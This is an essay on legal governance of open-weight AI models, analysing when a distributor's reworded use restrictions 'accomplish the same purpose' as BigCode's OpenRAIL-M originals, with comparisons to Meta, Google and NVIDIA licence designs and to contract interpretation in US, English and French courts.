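# Who Decides When a Rewritten AI Safety Restriction Is Equivalent to the Original

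## What does a purpose-based equivalence clause say?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, called weights, so that others can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, distinguish open-weight from open-source models because developers of open-weight models usually keep the training code and data private. The weights come with a licence, in which the licensor, the party that holds the rights in the model, sets out what others may do with it. Some licensors add use restrictions, which forbid using the model for stated purposes, such as writing malware, or with stated effects.

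Copies of a published model soon spread beyond the licensor. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of a model with 816 billion parameters on 15 October 2026. Unsloth, a company that repackages models, has published a converted copy, and its download page, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, is tagged with Meta's licence. Someone who downloads that copy may never visit Meta's site. In this chain, Meta is the licensor, Unsloth is a distributor (a party that receives a model under a licence and passes on the model or a modified version), and the person downloading is a recipient. The recipient may also fine-tune the model (train it further on other data) and pass on the result.

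A licensor who wants the restrictions to reach everyone in the chain needs a flow-down duty, which requires each distributor to impose the restrictions on the next party. The licensor can demand exact copying or use a looser equivalence clause, which accepts different wording that accomplishes the same purpose as the original. The clearest example of an equivalence clause is paragraph 5.1(b) of the BigCode OpenRAIL-M licence.

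### The BigCode licence, paragraph by paragraph

BigCode, an open research collaboration on language models that write code, published version 1 of its OpenRAIL-M licence in 2023 and released its StarCoder models under it. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, and M stands for model. Licences in this family let anyone use, modify and share a model free of charge, including commercially, but forbid a list of uses.

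That list is Attachment A, which has fourteen restrictions lettered (a) to (n). Restriction (a) rules out any use that violates any applicable law. Others are more specific. Restriction (c) covers malware, (m) covers medical advice "intended to be a substitute for professional medical advice", and (n) covers fully automated decisions in the justice system, law enforcement, immigration and asylum.

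Paragraph 4 makes the list binding in two ways. First, compliance with Attachment A is "a condition to the grants in this License Agreement", meaning the licensor's copyright and patent permissions. Second, whoever uses the model agrees not to use it for the restricted purposes, which is an ordinary contractual promise.

Paragraph 5.1 lets a distributor share the model "under any license of your choice", provided that the licence does not contradict Attachment A and meets one of two conditions. Under option (a), the licence includes paragraph 4 and Attachment A themselves. Option (b), the equivalence clause, allows use conditions "similar to Paragraph 4" and "a similar set of restrictions to those in Attachment A", each of which "must accomplish the same purpose" as its original. A rewrite must therefore preserve the purpose of both the sentences that make the restrictions binding and the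 list of restrictions. A distributor who changed "you agree not to" to "we encourage you not to" would fail on paragraph 4 even if they copied all fourteen restrictions word for word.

The ban on contradiction applies under both options and rules out some contracts that satisfy one of them. Suppose a distributor pastes Attachment A into a contract and then, in a schedule at the back, permits clinics to use the model in place of a doctor's diagnosis. The contract satisfies option (a) because it includes the restrictions, but it contradicts restriction (m). Conversely, a contract with no term on medical advice doesn't contradict any restriction, but it probably fails option (b) because nothing in it serves the purpose of the missing restriction.

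The definitions are broad. "Share" includes offering the model as a hosted service, so a company that sells access over the internet without releasing the weights is still a distributor. "Modifications of the Model" include other models trained on the original model's output.

Paragraph 5.2(a) requires the distributor to give recipients a copy of the original licence, whichever option it picks. If the distributor rewrites the restrictions under option (b), recipients therefore have both BigCode's list and the distributor's, and can compare them. The licence has no term that determines which list prevails if they differ.

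The licence also leaves a gap, because the distributor's contract must include paragraph 4 and Attachment A, or equivalents, but need not include paragraph 5. Neither paragraph 4 nor Attachment A contains a duty to bind the next party. A recipient who later becomes a distributor will find that duty in the enclosed copy of the original licence, but quite possibly not in the contract they agreed to.

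Paragraph 5 does not require the distributor to send the new wording to BigCode or anyone else for approval, and the licence names nobody to judge whether the wording accomplishes the same purpose.

### Why BigCode allowed other wording

In its official FAQ, BigCode explains that it allows rewording because a company may "already have commercial contracts with similar restrictions worded differently" and may prefer to keep using them. A company may also want a different format. For instance, BigCode would accept a contract that requires customers to use a product according to its documentation, if the documentation contains the restrictions. A distributor can change paragraph 4 in the same way as long as it keeps the paragraph's intent, which is that compliance remains a condition of use and users must agree not to use the model for the restricted purposes.

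In the FAQ's example, a company fine-tunes a BigCode model and builds a coding assistant on it. BigCode counts the assistant as a modification of the model, so when the company sells it, the terms of service must place the same or similar restrictions on end users. The company already has similar restrictions in its product contracts and its research agreements with partners, either as a clause in the main text or in "Compliance Documentation" that the contract refers to or attaches. It would have to adapt these standard forms heavily to add Attachment A, so it chooses option (b).

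This is a convincing case for having the option, but it gives little guidance on using it. The example contains no reworded restriction, so a drafter can't see a wording that passes or one that fails. BigCode's explanation of "a similar set of restrictions" doesn't help much either, because it defines them as restrictions in a different wording or format "that accomplish the same purpose", which is the phrase the drafter wanted explained.

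Paragraph 5.2(b) also sets a test of equivalence for documentation. Anyone who shares a modified model must add documentation "of the same or better quality". According to the FAQ, a fine-tuned StarCoder needs a model card (the standard description published with a model) with the same sections and the same accuracy as the original card, plus an account of the changes. Someone could check most of that by comparing the two cards, but BigCode offers no similar checklist for the restrictions.

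The FAQ contains something close to a rewording, though BigCode did not present it as one. Restriction (f) forbids placing generated content "in any public context" without "expressly and intelligibly disclaiming" that a machine produced it. BigCode explains that, for a coding assistant, the company must make clear to users of the app that a model generated the code. The paraphrase is sensible, and most people would probably accept that it has the same purpose. But it is a different restriction, because it requires disclosure to the app's paying users, who may be working entirely in private, rather than to the public.

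### Three other designs

BigCode started from a stricter rule. Under its *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License*, dated 22 December 2022, a distributor may release a modified model on different terms but must include "at minimum" the same use restrictions as the original "as an enforceable provision" of whatever agreement it uses. The approach came from BigScience, the earlier project that produced the language model BLOOM. According to RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, BigScience's rule lets a distributor use any type of licence or legal agreement on the sole condition of embedding Section 5 and Attachment A. Distributors could therefore choose the contract and add their own restrictions, but they had no express permission to reword the ones they received. A faithful paraphrase arguably still counts as "the same" restriction, but BigCode evidently thought rewording worth a separate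 option, which it added in a revision that also changed several of the restrictions.

One advantage of the 2022 text over its successor is that paragraph 5 obliges users to require their own users to comply with that same paragraph, so each new user takes on the same duty.

Meta and, until 2026, Google kept the restrictions in a separate policy on their websites. Meta's *LLAMA 2 Community License* (2023) requires users to follow an Acceptable Use Policy that is "hereby incorporated by reference into this Agreement". Incorporation by reference is a standard contract device that makes an outside document part of the agreement. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which governed earlier Gemma models, incorporated a Prohibited Use Policy in the same way. Distributors could add terms for their modified versions, as long as those terms did not conflict with Google's.

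This design gives a distributor nothing to reword, but the original licensor can still change the wording. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* links near the start to "the most recent copy", so the policy online next year may differ from the one a user read this year.

NVIDIA's clause compares safeguards, whereas BigCode's compares wording. The first NVIDIA Open Model License, which NVIDIA (2024) released on 14 June 2024, had no guardrail clause. In the version of 28 April 2025, NVIDIA (2025) added one under which anyone who bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model automatically lost all rights under the licence. Read literally, this applied even to a developer who replaced NVIDIA's filter with a better one. On 24 October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) limited the penalty to those who remove a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case".

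A guardrail here is a technical mechanism, so an engineer could make at least part of the comparison by giving the old and new filters the same prompts and counting what gets through. The words "appropriate for your use case" make the comparison harder, because a hospital and a games studio need filters that block different things. NVIDIA, like BigCode, named nobody to decide whether the filters are equivalent, even though the loss of rights is automatic. The clause is only loosely a flow-down duty. It binds whoever alters the guardrail, and it reaches later recipients because a distributor of the model must give them a copy of the whole agreement.

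NVIDIA's newer licences drop the demand. The Nemotron licence of 15 December 2025, which covers a family of language models, has no guardrail clause and no reference to NVIDIA's "Trustworthy AI" terms, which the October agreement had made binding on users (NVIDIA, 2025). The NVIDIA Open Model Agreement of 2 April 2026 uses nearly the same text and also omits both (NVIDIA, 2026). Both licences are irrevocable, except that they end for users who bring certain patent or copyright suits. Models already released under the October 2025 text presumably remain subject to it. The separate NVIDIA Community Model License bans bypassing guardrails outright, with no option to substitute a similar one.

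### How common use restrictions are now

Most popular open-weight models have no use restrictions. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, as of 11 January 2026. They found that 106 of them (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, their general term for a set of use restrictions. These were models under custom licences with built-in restrictions (17.8% of the 500) and Gemma models, which have a separate policy (3.4%). Another 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use a model for any purpose. The 17.8% includes Llama licences and DeepSeek's agreement as well as RAILs, so equivalence clauses like BigCode's can govern only part of it.

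Two counting choices affect these figures. Chae and colleagues left out Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including it would bring the share of models with some kind of use policy to about 40%, though a policy that the licence never mentions may not bind anyone. The permissive group also includes ten models under a licence labelled "Nvidia-open". If that is the Open Model License, the version in force in January 2026 included the guardrail clause and the ethics terms, so "permissive" understates its restrictions.

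Since that count, two large developers have moved further from restrictions. Gemma 4, which came out in spring 2026, was the first Gemma release under Apache 2.0, according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026). On 28 May, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would use a new permissive licence, OpenMDW-1.1, for future releases of Nemotron and three other model families. OpenMDW-1.1 lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" if they keep the licence text and notices. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) told the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences, that by 13 August NVIDIA had applied the licence to 19 models and the start-up Arcee AI had applied it to six. Distributors of these models have no use restrictions to pass on or reword.

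By contrast, Meta's largest open model, Muse Spark Open, has a custom licence with an acceptable use policy. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that the terms extend to the model's derivatives and outputs. But Meta's smaller Muse Glimmer is under Apache 2.0, according to *Meta AI*, a page from the model-hosting company Baseten.

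## When do two wordings accomplish the same purpose?

A distributor who rewords BigCode's restrictions needs a way to compare the old wording with the new. Counting shared words doesn't work well. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, counted the two-word sequences that use restrictions in different AI licences share, and found that most licences overlapped by at least 10% with at least one other. They also print three harassment restrictions that they regard as similar. One, from BigScience, forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Another, from Meta's Llama policy, forbids bullying, threatening, abusing or harassing individuals or groups, as well as encouraging such behaviour or helping others with it. These two share no two-word sequence, although most people would say that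 they aim at much the same behaviour.

Two wordings can also be nearly identical and forbid different things. BigCode's licence of December 2022 restricted discrimination by legally protected characteristics. Version 1, the licence with the equivalence clause, dropped the words "or which has the effect of" from that restriction. Fourteen of the sixteen two-word sequences in the newer restriction also appear in the older one, but the newer one covers only intended discrimination.

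### The parts of a restriction

Breaking a restriction into parts helps show what a rewrite has changed. Rewording can change whom the restriction binds, the act it forbids, the target of the act, what the user must have in mind (the mental element), how serious or likely the result must be (the threshold), and the exceptions.

The harassment restrictions differ in several of these. BigScience's covers defaming, disparaging and harassing. Meta's leaves out defamation and disparagement but adds promotion, incitement and facilitation, so it covers someone who runs a service for bullies but doesn't bully anyone. BigScience's "others" can include a company, while Meta's clause refers to individuals and groups, and a company is not an individual and fits only awkwardly as a group. McDuff and colleagues print a third wording, from Google's policy for Gemma, which sets a lower threshold. It covers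 content that "may harm" people, so the content need not have hurt anyone yet.

A drafter can easily change whom a restriction binds without meaning to. BigCode's list opens with "You agree not to". In a standard sales contract, the drafter might replace "You" with "the Customer", which could leave out a contractor who works on the customer's account.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorts 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 restrictions. Nearly all the clauses simply prohibit a use, but some have caveats. For instance, the restriction on medical advice exempts use under a medical professional's oversight.

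The wording about intent needs the most care. A restriction can cover only users who mean to do harm, or it can cover anyone whose use does harm. An edit as small as adding the word "intentionally" can exempt every user who causes harm through carelessness.

### Loss and gain

Call the set of uses that the original restrictions forbid O, and the set that the rewrite forbids R. The loss is every use in O that is missing from R. The gain is every use in R that is missing from O. A perfect paraphrase has neither. (After several rounds of rewording, someone also has to decide which earlier text supplies O.)

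Suppose that the original forbids 100 uses, and that the rewrite keeps 90 of those bans and adds 15 others. The rewrite then forbids 105 uses, so the distributor could truthfully claim to forbid more than BigCode does, even though 10% of the original bans are gone. Comparing only the totals hides this loss because new bans offset the missing ones.

Real uses can't be counted directly, so someone would have to write a list of test cases and check each one against both texts. The result would depend on who wrote the list and on how much weight each case gets, because some uses do more harm than others. If each of the ten uses the rewrite no longer covers does five times as much harm as each of the ninety it still covers, the rewrite leaves out 50 of 140 units of harm, or about 36%.

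A distributor who wants to make up for removing some restrictions by adding others can cite the word "set" in support. Option (b) requires "a similar set of restrictions" with the same "purpose", in the singular, as those in Attachment A, not fourteen matching restrictions. "Similar" also allows some difference, and *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) uses the same word to summarise the duty: distributors must include the same set of restrictions "or a similar one". Version 1 also lacks the phrase "at minimum", which BigCode's 2022 licence had used to require the same restrictions, clearly allowing additions but not removals.

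The word "set" surely lets a distributor rearrange the restrictions. A policy that leaves defamation out of its harassment clause but forbids it three clauses later still forbids it, and should not fail because of its layout. Replacing one restriction with a different one is harder to defend. If a distributor drops the ban on discrimination and adds a ban on gambling sites, the new policy protects different people from a different harm, and a job applicant whom the model discriminates against loses protection. In its FAQ for version 1, BigCode also describes OpenRAIL licences as allowing free reuse on the basis that the use restrictions "always apply", which is hard to reconcile with replacing some of them.

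Gains are irrelevant to the separate ban on contradicting Attachment A, and a loss breaches it only if the new licence permits the lost use. That permission may come from a sentence far from the restrictions. Suppose a distributor's version of BigCode's restriction (n), on fully automated decisions, mentions courts and police but leaves out immigration and asylum. If the contract also lets customers use the model "for any purpose not listed below", it permits automated asylum decisions, which contradicts restriction (n), and any other loss would contradict Attachment A in the same way.

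### How broadly to state the purpose

Loss and gain describe what each text forbids. The equivalence clause has a looser test, because a rewrite could stop forbidding a few uses and still serve the original's purpose. But a single restriction can have several plausible purposes. Restriction (l), on discrimination based on legally protected characteristics, could be meant to prevent misuse, discrimination or discriminatory effects. Lawyers call this the problem of the level of generality.

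Whether two wordings accomplish the same purpose often depends on how broadly the purpose is described. If the purpose is to prevent misuse, a distributor could replace restriction (l) with a ban on building weapons, since that also prevents misuse, but hardly anyone would accept this. If the purpose is to prevent discrimination, the replacement has to be about discrimination but may be able to require intent. It can't require intent if the purpose is to prevent discriminatory effects. On the narrowest description, the purpose is to prevent exactly the uses that the restriction forbids. A rewrite would then have to forbid all of those uses, and the distributor could change only the style.

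BigCode's licence gives little help with this. The only purpose it states, in the preamble, is "to prevent misuse of the Model", which covers all fourteen restrictions. Legislatures often provide more. Stack (2019), in *The Enacted Purposes Canon*, notes that many US federal statutes include a statement of purpose in the enacted text, and argues that courts should, as a basic principle, avoid reading a statute in a way that negates its stated purposes. A sentence under each restriction stating its purpose would have given distributors similar guidance.

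A declaration of purpose wouldn't have settled everything. In the lecture *Purpose in Law and in Interpretation*, Sales (2024), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, warned that such a declaration needs interpretation itself and may be incomplete. He also observed that disputes about meaning tend to turn into disputes about purpose. Under an equivalence clause, the dispute is about purpose from the start. Courts have methods for inferring an unwritten purpose, but a distributor has to choose the wording long before a court sees it.

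The drafters' comments narrow down the purpose a little. In its FAQ, BigCode explains that its list of restricted uses includes those where a code model could do harm because of the user's intent or the model's technical limitations. The second reason goes back to the May 2022 licence for BLOOM, which *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces. In that licence, BigScience told users that it had based some of the restrictions on the limitations described in BLOOM's model cards.

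An intent requirement suits a restriction against malicious users. It makes much less sense in a restriction against relying on a model for something it does badly, because people who do that usually mean well.

A summary can easily lose this difference. The 2024 classification by McDuff and colleagues has a single category for discrimination based on legally protected characteristics, and it doesn't distinguish intent from effect. That is reasonable, because they were mapping the subjects that licences cover. But a distributor who used the categories as a checklist would find that BigCode's 2022 text and version 1 both match the same category.

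### BigCode's own revision

The two BigCode licences make a good test case because the same project rewrote its own list of restrictions in under five months. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, an FAQ on the 2022 licence, describes that licence as an interim version. The wording of restrictions (a) to (d) and (f) barely changed afterwards, but the other nine were reworded more substantially.

| Restriction | December 2022 | Version 1 | What changed |
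|---|---|---|---|
| (e) Personal information | Information that "can be used to harm an individual" | Sharing it "with the purpose of Harming others" | Purpose replaces potential for harm |
| (g) Harassment | To defame, disparage or harass | To do so "intentionally" | Intent requirement |
| (h) Impersonation | Without the person's consent | "For purposes of deception" | Deception replaces lack of consent |
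| (i) Automated decisions on legal rights or obligations | No exception | Exception for a clear notice that a machine was responsible | New exception |
| (j) Discrimination or harm based on behaviour or personality | "Intended to or which has the effect of" | "Intended to" | Effect dropped |
| (k) Exploiting vulnerable groups | To exploit | To "intentionally exploit" | Intent requirement |
| (l) Discrimination by protected characteristics | "Intended to or which has the effect of" | "Intended to" | Effect dropped |
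| (m) Medical advice | All medical advice and interpretation of results | Only if "intended to be a substitute" for professional care | Intent requirement |
| (n) Justice, policing, immigration, asylum | Generating information for use in these processes | "Fully automated decision making" in them | Higher threshold |

Seven of the nine restrictions now depend on someone's purpose or intention, which narrows what they cover. A company that carelessly publishes a data set full of home addresses breaches the 2022 version of restriction (e) but not the new one. A news site that prints a model's false accusation against a real person without checking it may well defame that person, but not intentionally, so restriction (g) no longer applies. Other losses of coverage seem sensible, since the 2022 version of restriction (m) covered even an app that explains blood test results and tells people to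 take them to their doctor.

Restriction (n) may have been weakened the most. The 2022 text forbade generating information for use in law enforcement or the courts, and gave the example of predicting that someone will commit a crime. Version 1 allows a risk score as long as a judge or officer makes the decision. Restriction (k) hardly changed. It already applied only to people who exploit a group's vulnerabilities "in order to" distort someone's behaviour, so it is difficult to think of a use that adding "intentionally" newly allows.

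The two wordings of restriction (h) each forbid something the other allows. An openly labelled parody that imitates a politician without permission breaches the 2022 text but not version 1, because it deceives nobody. An actor who lends her voice to a telephone scam has consented, so only version 1 forbids the scammers from imitating her.

The exception in restriction (i) is ambiguous. The restriction covers automated decisions that adversely affect someone's legal rights and those that create or change an obligation. The exception applies when the user discloses that "the creation or modification of the obligation" is machine generated, so it seems to apply only to obligations. This reading fits the example in BigCode's FAQ, in which nobody may use the model to generate and activate a smart contract (an agreement that software carries out automatically) without disclosing that a model did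 so. But a distributor who read the exception more broadly could put a notice on an automated refusal of welfare benefits and conclude that the refusal complied with the restriction.

BigCode has widened some restrictions by defining "Harm" to include physical, mental, psychological, financial and reputational damage, pain or loss. The 2022 licence left the word undefined, so a user could have argued that lost income or a damaged reputation didn't count. The definition only widens restriction (d), on spreading false information in order to harm others, because that restriction already required a harmful purpose. In restrictions (e) and (j), more kinds of injury now count, but fewer people are responsible for them because the mental element is narrower. The definition doesn't affect restriction (l), which doesn't mention harm.

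*StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) gives a general reason for BigCode's revision, describing the new licence as "more commercially viable" for companies that want to use and distribute the model. That could equally explain the intent requirements or the freedom to reword.

The FAQ for version 1 is no clearer. BigCode lists the "core modifications" it made to the earlier BigScience licence, and the only one it mentions for Attachment A is the ban on malware, which the 2022 text already had. The drafters may have considered the intent requirements clarifications, which would be some evidence that they saw no change of purpose, or they may just have left them out of a short list.

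### A hiring tool that discriminates without intent

Would version 1 pass its own test against the 2022 text? The question is hypothetical. Hughes and colleagues record that BigCode released SantaCoder under the 2022 licence and StarCoder, a later and much larger model, under version 1. BigCode was the licensor setting terms for a new model, so it did not have to provide an equivalent list. The 2022 licence had no equivalence clause either. The question would arise if a distributor had received a model with the 2022 restrictions and a clause like paragraph 5.1(b), and had passed the model on with version 1's list.

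One of the distributor's customers fine-tunes the model on its own past hiring decisions to rank job applicants by their CVs. The tool learns to place women below equally qualified men. Nobody intended this, and nobody at the company has noticed. The 2022 version of restriction (l) forbids the tool because it has the effect of discriminating. Version 1's restriction (l) does not, because nobody intends to discriminate, so the prohibition on this tool is lost unless another restriction covers it.

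Since the clause compares sets, another restriction in version 1 might still prohibit the tool. Restriction (j) now requires intent too. Restriction (i) covers only fully automated decisions, so it doesn't apply if a recruiter makes the final choice. Even if the tool decides alone, it isn't obvious that a rejected applicant has lost a legal right. Restriction (a) prohibits uses that violate applicable law, so in a country that prohibits unintended discrimination in hiring, the tool breaches it and there is no loss. The tool might also violate other laws on hiring software. McDuff and colleagues mention that the EU's AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use and attaches conditions such as human oversight. But in a country that prohibits only intended discrimination and has no such rules, no restriction in version 1 applies.

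A defender of version 1 can't rely too heavily on restriction (a). BigCode explains in the FAQ that people will use the model all over the world, and that some countries may have no laws protecting individuals from the uses on the list. National law may vary, but the contractual restrictions will be the same. If equal protection everywhere is part of the purpose, a rewrite that protects applicants in one country but not in another does not accomplish it.

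The drafters also knew that a model can be biased without anyone intending it. The same FAQ gives "biased outputs" as an example of model failure or malfunction. In slides from August 2023, Li (2023) reported that StarCoder was less stereotypical overall than LLaMA and CodeGen, a comparison of the models themselves that doesn't depend on any user's intentions. So it is quite plausible that the 2022 ban on discriminatory effects was one of the restrictions that addressed a technical limitation.

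One argument for version 1 is that an effects test is hard to comply with. Almost any ranking of applicants will put some group lower than another, and the 2022 version of restriction (l) contains no threshold for the size of the gap and no exception for a gap that the job itself explains. Restriction (j) was worse because it covered discrimination by "personal or personality characteristics", which arguably includes choosing the more diligent of two applicants. A company could breach either restriction immediately and have no way of knowing. This is a good reason to change the restrictions, but it doesn't show that the old and new texts have the same purpose. BigCode could have dealt with the problem while giving up less of the original restrictions, for example by requiring companies to test for gaps between groups and correct the ones they find.

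What counts as intended is also unclear. Suppose the company audits its tool, finds that women rank lower and keeps using it. Version 1 does not define "intended" or specify whose intention counts, the employer's or the model supplier's. If knowingly continuing to use the tool counts as intent, the loss in coverage is limited to companies that are unaware of the problem, and they have a reason not to audit their tools.

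Version 1 accomplishes the same purpose if the list is meant only to prevent misuse, but not if restriction (l) is meant to prevent discriminatory effects. The serious dispute is over an intermediate purpose, preventing discrimination. BigCode's remarks about equal restrictions everywhere and the limits of the technology count against version 1 on that reading. A distributor who made the same edits to restrictions (j) and (l) under an equivalence clause would be taking a real risk. The edit to (k) would pass on almost any reading because it removes almost nothing from the restriction.

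## How would a court read the clause?

Whether that distributor wins may depend on which court hears the case, because courts differ over how far a judge may look beyond the words of a contract. A textual reading gives most weight to the ordinary meaning of those words, and a purposive reading to what the parties wanted the term to achieve.

BigCode's licence has no governing-law clause to name the country or state whose law applies, so a court would have to choose. Under the Rome I Regulation, a court in the European Union would generally apply the law of the place where the party whose performance defines the contract is based, which in a free licence is probably the licensor. American courts look for the state with the most significant relationship to the contract. Neither test gives a clear answer here, because two companies, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, organised BigCode, according to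 the OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement*. Hugging Face is based in New York and ServiceNow in California, and those states have opposite traditions on reading contracts. The distributor's own contract may also choose a different law, such as England's, and the court would then need to use English law to work out what the rewritten restrictions forbid.

An American court would usually interpret "the same purpose" as best it can, even if it found the phrase vague. Kate Downing, a licensing lawyer, has argued that vagueness would make some RAIL restrictions unenforceable. Another licensing lawyer, Mitchell, replies in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?* that contract law has no rule that removes terms for being vague. A court can hold that a whole agreement is too indefinite to be a contract, but it rarely does, and the distributor would then have no licence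 at all. Under paragraph 13 of BigCode's licence, the rest of the agreement survives if one provision is unenforceable, so striking out option (b) would leave the distributor with option (a), which is to copy the restrictions.

### New York and California

American contract law is mostly state law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises it in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981), which courts often follow but don't have to. Under section 202, courts read words in light of all the circumstances and give "great weight" to the parties' principal purpose if they can determine it. Under section 211, courts should, where reasonable, read a standard form such as BigCode's licence the same way for everyone in a similar position, whatever each of them knew about the terms. Two distributors who make the same edit should then get the same answer, even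 if only one has read BigCode's FAQ.

New York courts start from the document. The leading case, the New York Court of Appeals' *W.W.W. Associates, Inc. v. Giancontieri* (1990), concerned a contract for the sale of land that let "either party" cancel if a lawsuit over the land was still going on after 1 June 1987. The buyer wanted to go ahead anyway and offered evidence that the clause had been added for the buyer's benefit alone, so the buyer could waive it. The sellers didn't dispute that account, but the court refused to consider the evidence because nobody may use outside evidence to create an ambiguity in a clear and complete document. Its reasons for this rule included fraud, fading memories and the risk that juries would misjudge the evidence.

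In *Hudson-Port Ewen Associates, L.P. v. Kuo* (1991), the New York Court of Appeals excluded outside evidence even though one clause was ambiguous, because the rest of the contract resolved the ambiguity. New York courts have applied the same approach to the word "use" in a software agreement.

But New York judges do consider purpose. In the land case, the New York Court of Appeals read the whole contract "to determine its purpose and intent", and found in its text a reason for the sellers to want a right to cancel. They were lending the buyer two-thirds of the price, and might have preferred a cash sale if the lawsuit dragged on.

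The leading California case is *Pacific Gas & E. Co. v. G. W. Thomas Drayage etc. Co.* (1968). A contractor repairing a steam turbine had promised to indemnify the power company against "all loss" from injury to property. A metal cover fell and damaged the turbine itself, at a cost of $25,144.51. The contractor wanted to prove, partly from how the two companies had acted under earlier contracts, that the promise covered only other people's property. The trial judge thought the words were plain and wouldn't hear the evidence. The California Supreme Court reversed, holding that a judge must at least consider such evidence, and must admit it if it supports a meaning to which the words are "reasonably susceptible". Chief Justice Traynor pointed to earlier cases in which "ton" had meant 2,240 pounds and "United Kingdom" had included Ireland. The Daily Journal's *Admitting extrinsic evidence in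 California* traces the rule to Arthur Corbin, the contracts scholar whom Traynor quoted.

The contract's wording still limits how a judge can read it. "Either party" can hardly mean "the buyer", so a California judge might have heard the evidence in the land case and reached the same result. But hearing evidence takes time and money. In *Trident Center* (1988), the federal judge Alex Kozinski applied California's rule while complaining that it left even the clearest contract open to attack.

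### England and France

English judges have disagreed about the same problem. In the House of Lords' *Investors Compensation Scheme v. West Bromwich Building Society* (1997), investors had signed over their legal claims to a compensation scheme. They kept "any claim (whether sounding in rescission for undue influence or otherwise)" that would reduce their debt to a building society. Rescission means undoing a contract. Grammatically, the wording covered every claim that would reduce the debt, including claims for damages. The majority held that it covered only claims for rescission, as if the words "sounding in rescission" came before the opening bracket.

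Lord Hoffmann, for the majority, said that a contract means what it would convey to a reasonable person with the background knowledge available to both parties. That background includes almost anything except the parties' earlier negotiations and their statements of what they privately intended. It can even show that the parties used the wrong words. Lord Lloyd dissented. He accepted purposive interpretation where a judge can identify the purpose "with reasonable certainty", but thought the majority's interpretation was creative.

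The UK Supreme Court's *Arnold v Britton and Others* (2015) gave more weight to the words. The tenants of holiday chalets paid a service charge of £90, which rose by 10% every three years in most leases but every year in others. According to the court's press summary, *Arnold (Respondent) v Britton and others (Appellants)* (2015), a tenant with the yearly version of a 1980 lease would owe over £550,000 a year by 2072, compared with about £1,600 under the three-yearly version. The tenants argued that the yearly sum was only a ceiling on a fair share of the costs. The judges held them to the words by four to one, since a court doesn't rescue people from an imprudent bargain. Lord Carnwath, dissenting, thought the purpose was to share the cost of maintaining the site, and that only the clearest words could justify such an improbable result.

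The chalet leases also had something close to an equivalence clause, in which the landlord promised that other leases would contain "the like obligations" or ones "as similar thereto as the circumstances permit". The tenants relied on this to try to reduce their charges to the level in the earlier leases, but the court wouldn't imply a term that conflicted with the express ones. By analogy, a distributor's promise to BigCode to impose equivalent restrictions would not normally add them to a customer's contract that lacks them.

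The UK Supreme Court tried to end the argument over textual and contextual reading in *Wood v. Capita Insurance Services Limited* (2017). RPC's *Contractual interpretation* (2017) recounts that the buyer of an insurance broker had an indemnity for losses arising from "claims or complaints" about mis-selling. The broker had reported its own mis-selling to the regulator without any customer complaining, and the court held that the indemnity didn't apply. Lord Hodge said judges use textual and contextual reading together. A sophisticated contract drafted by professionals can often be read mainly from its text, while an informal one may need more context. If a professional text is unclear, the purpose of similar provisions in contracts of the same type can help judges interpret it.

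BigCode's licence fits both descriptions. BigCode lists thirteen co-authors, including experienced lawyers, but the text is short and its central test is undefined. Earlier licences in the family had problems too. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), Mitchell concluded that he could argue both ways on whether BigScience's flow-down duty obliged a distributor to act against customers who broke the restrictions. An English judge would therefore have good reason to consult the context. In *Arnold v Britton & Ors* (2015), McCormick summarises the principle that the less clear the words are, the more readily a court may depart from their natural meaning, though it shouldn't search for drafting mistakes to justify doing so.

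Article 1188 of France's Civil Code requires judges to seek the parties' common intention rather than stop at the literal meaning of the words. If they can't find one, they adopt the meaning that a reasonable person in the same situation would give. Article 1192 bars them from distorting clear and precise terms under the guise of interpretation, but "the same purpose" is hardly precise. French judges, unlike English ones, may also consider negotiations. But BigCode and a distributor rarely negotiate, so a French court would probably use the reasonable person's reading.

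### The scholars' dispute

Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott, two American law professors, make the best-known case for textual reading, limited to contracts between firms, in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (2003). Suppose a judge who reads only the contract makes mistakes that favour each side equally often. Extra evidence would make individual rulings more accurate without changing the average, so a firm that cares about average returns would rather save the money that evidence costs. Firms also need to rely on their wording. If outside evidence is always welcome, a party that regrets a deal can force a trial by claiming that ordinary words had a private meaning. *Has the Rainy Sky Dried Up?* (2016) similarly argues that once a contract is complete, its words stand, even if one side failed to foresee something.

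This argument is much weaker for a model licence. Many distributors are individuals or tiny companies, and one adverse ruling could end their business, so they can't rely on errors averaging out. The errors may not average out anyway, because a judge who always describes purposes narrowly will always favour the licensor. Schwartz and Scott's theory also concerns bargains whose losses fall on the parties, whereas a model licence can affect people who never agreed to it, such as a job applicant whom the model rejects.

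Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, takes the other side in *Purposive Interpretation in Law* (2005). He argues that people make contracts to achieve things, so a judge who enforces the words against the parties' shared aim enforces a deal that neither of them made. Judges may still only choose a meaning that the language can bear. In an ordinary contract, Barak gives priority to the aim that the parties actually shared, and if they shared none, the judge asks what reasonable parties would have wanted. Duncan (2015) describes a similar English position in *Oxwich Park*, which ranks a contract's commercial purpose above "niceties of language" and resolves doubt in favour of the parties' reasonable expectations.

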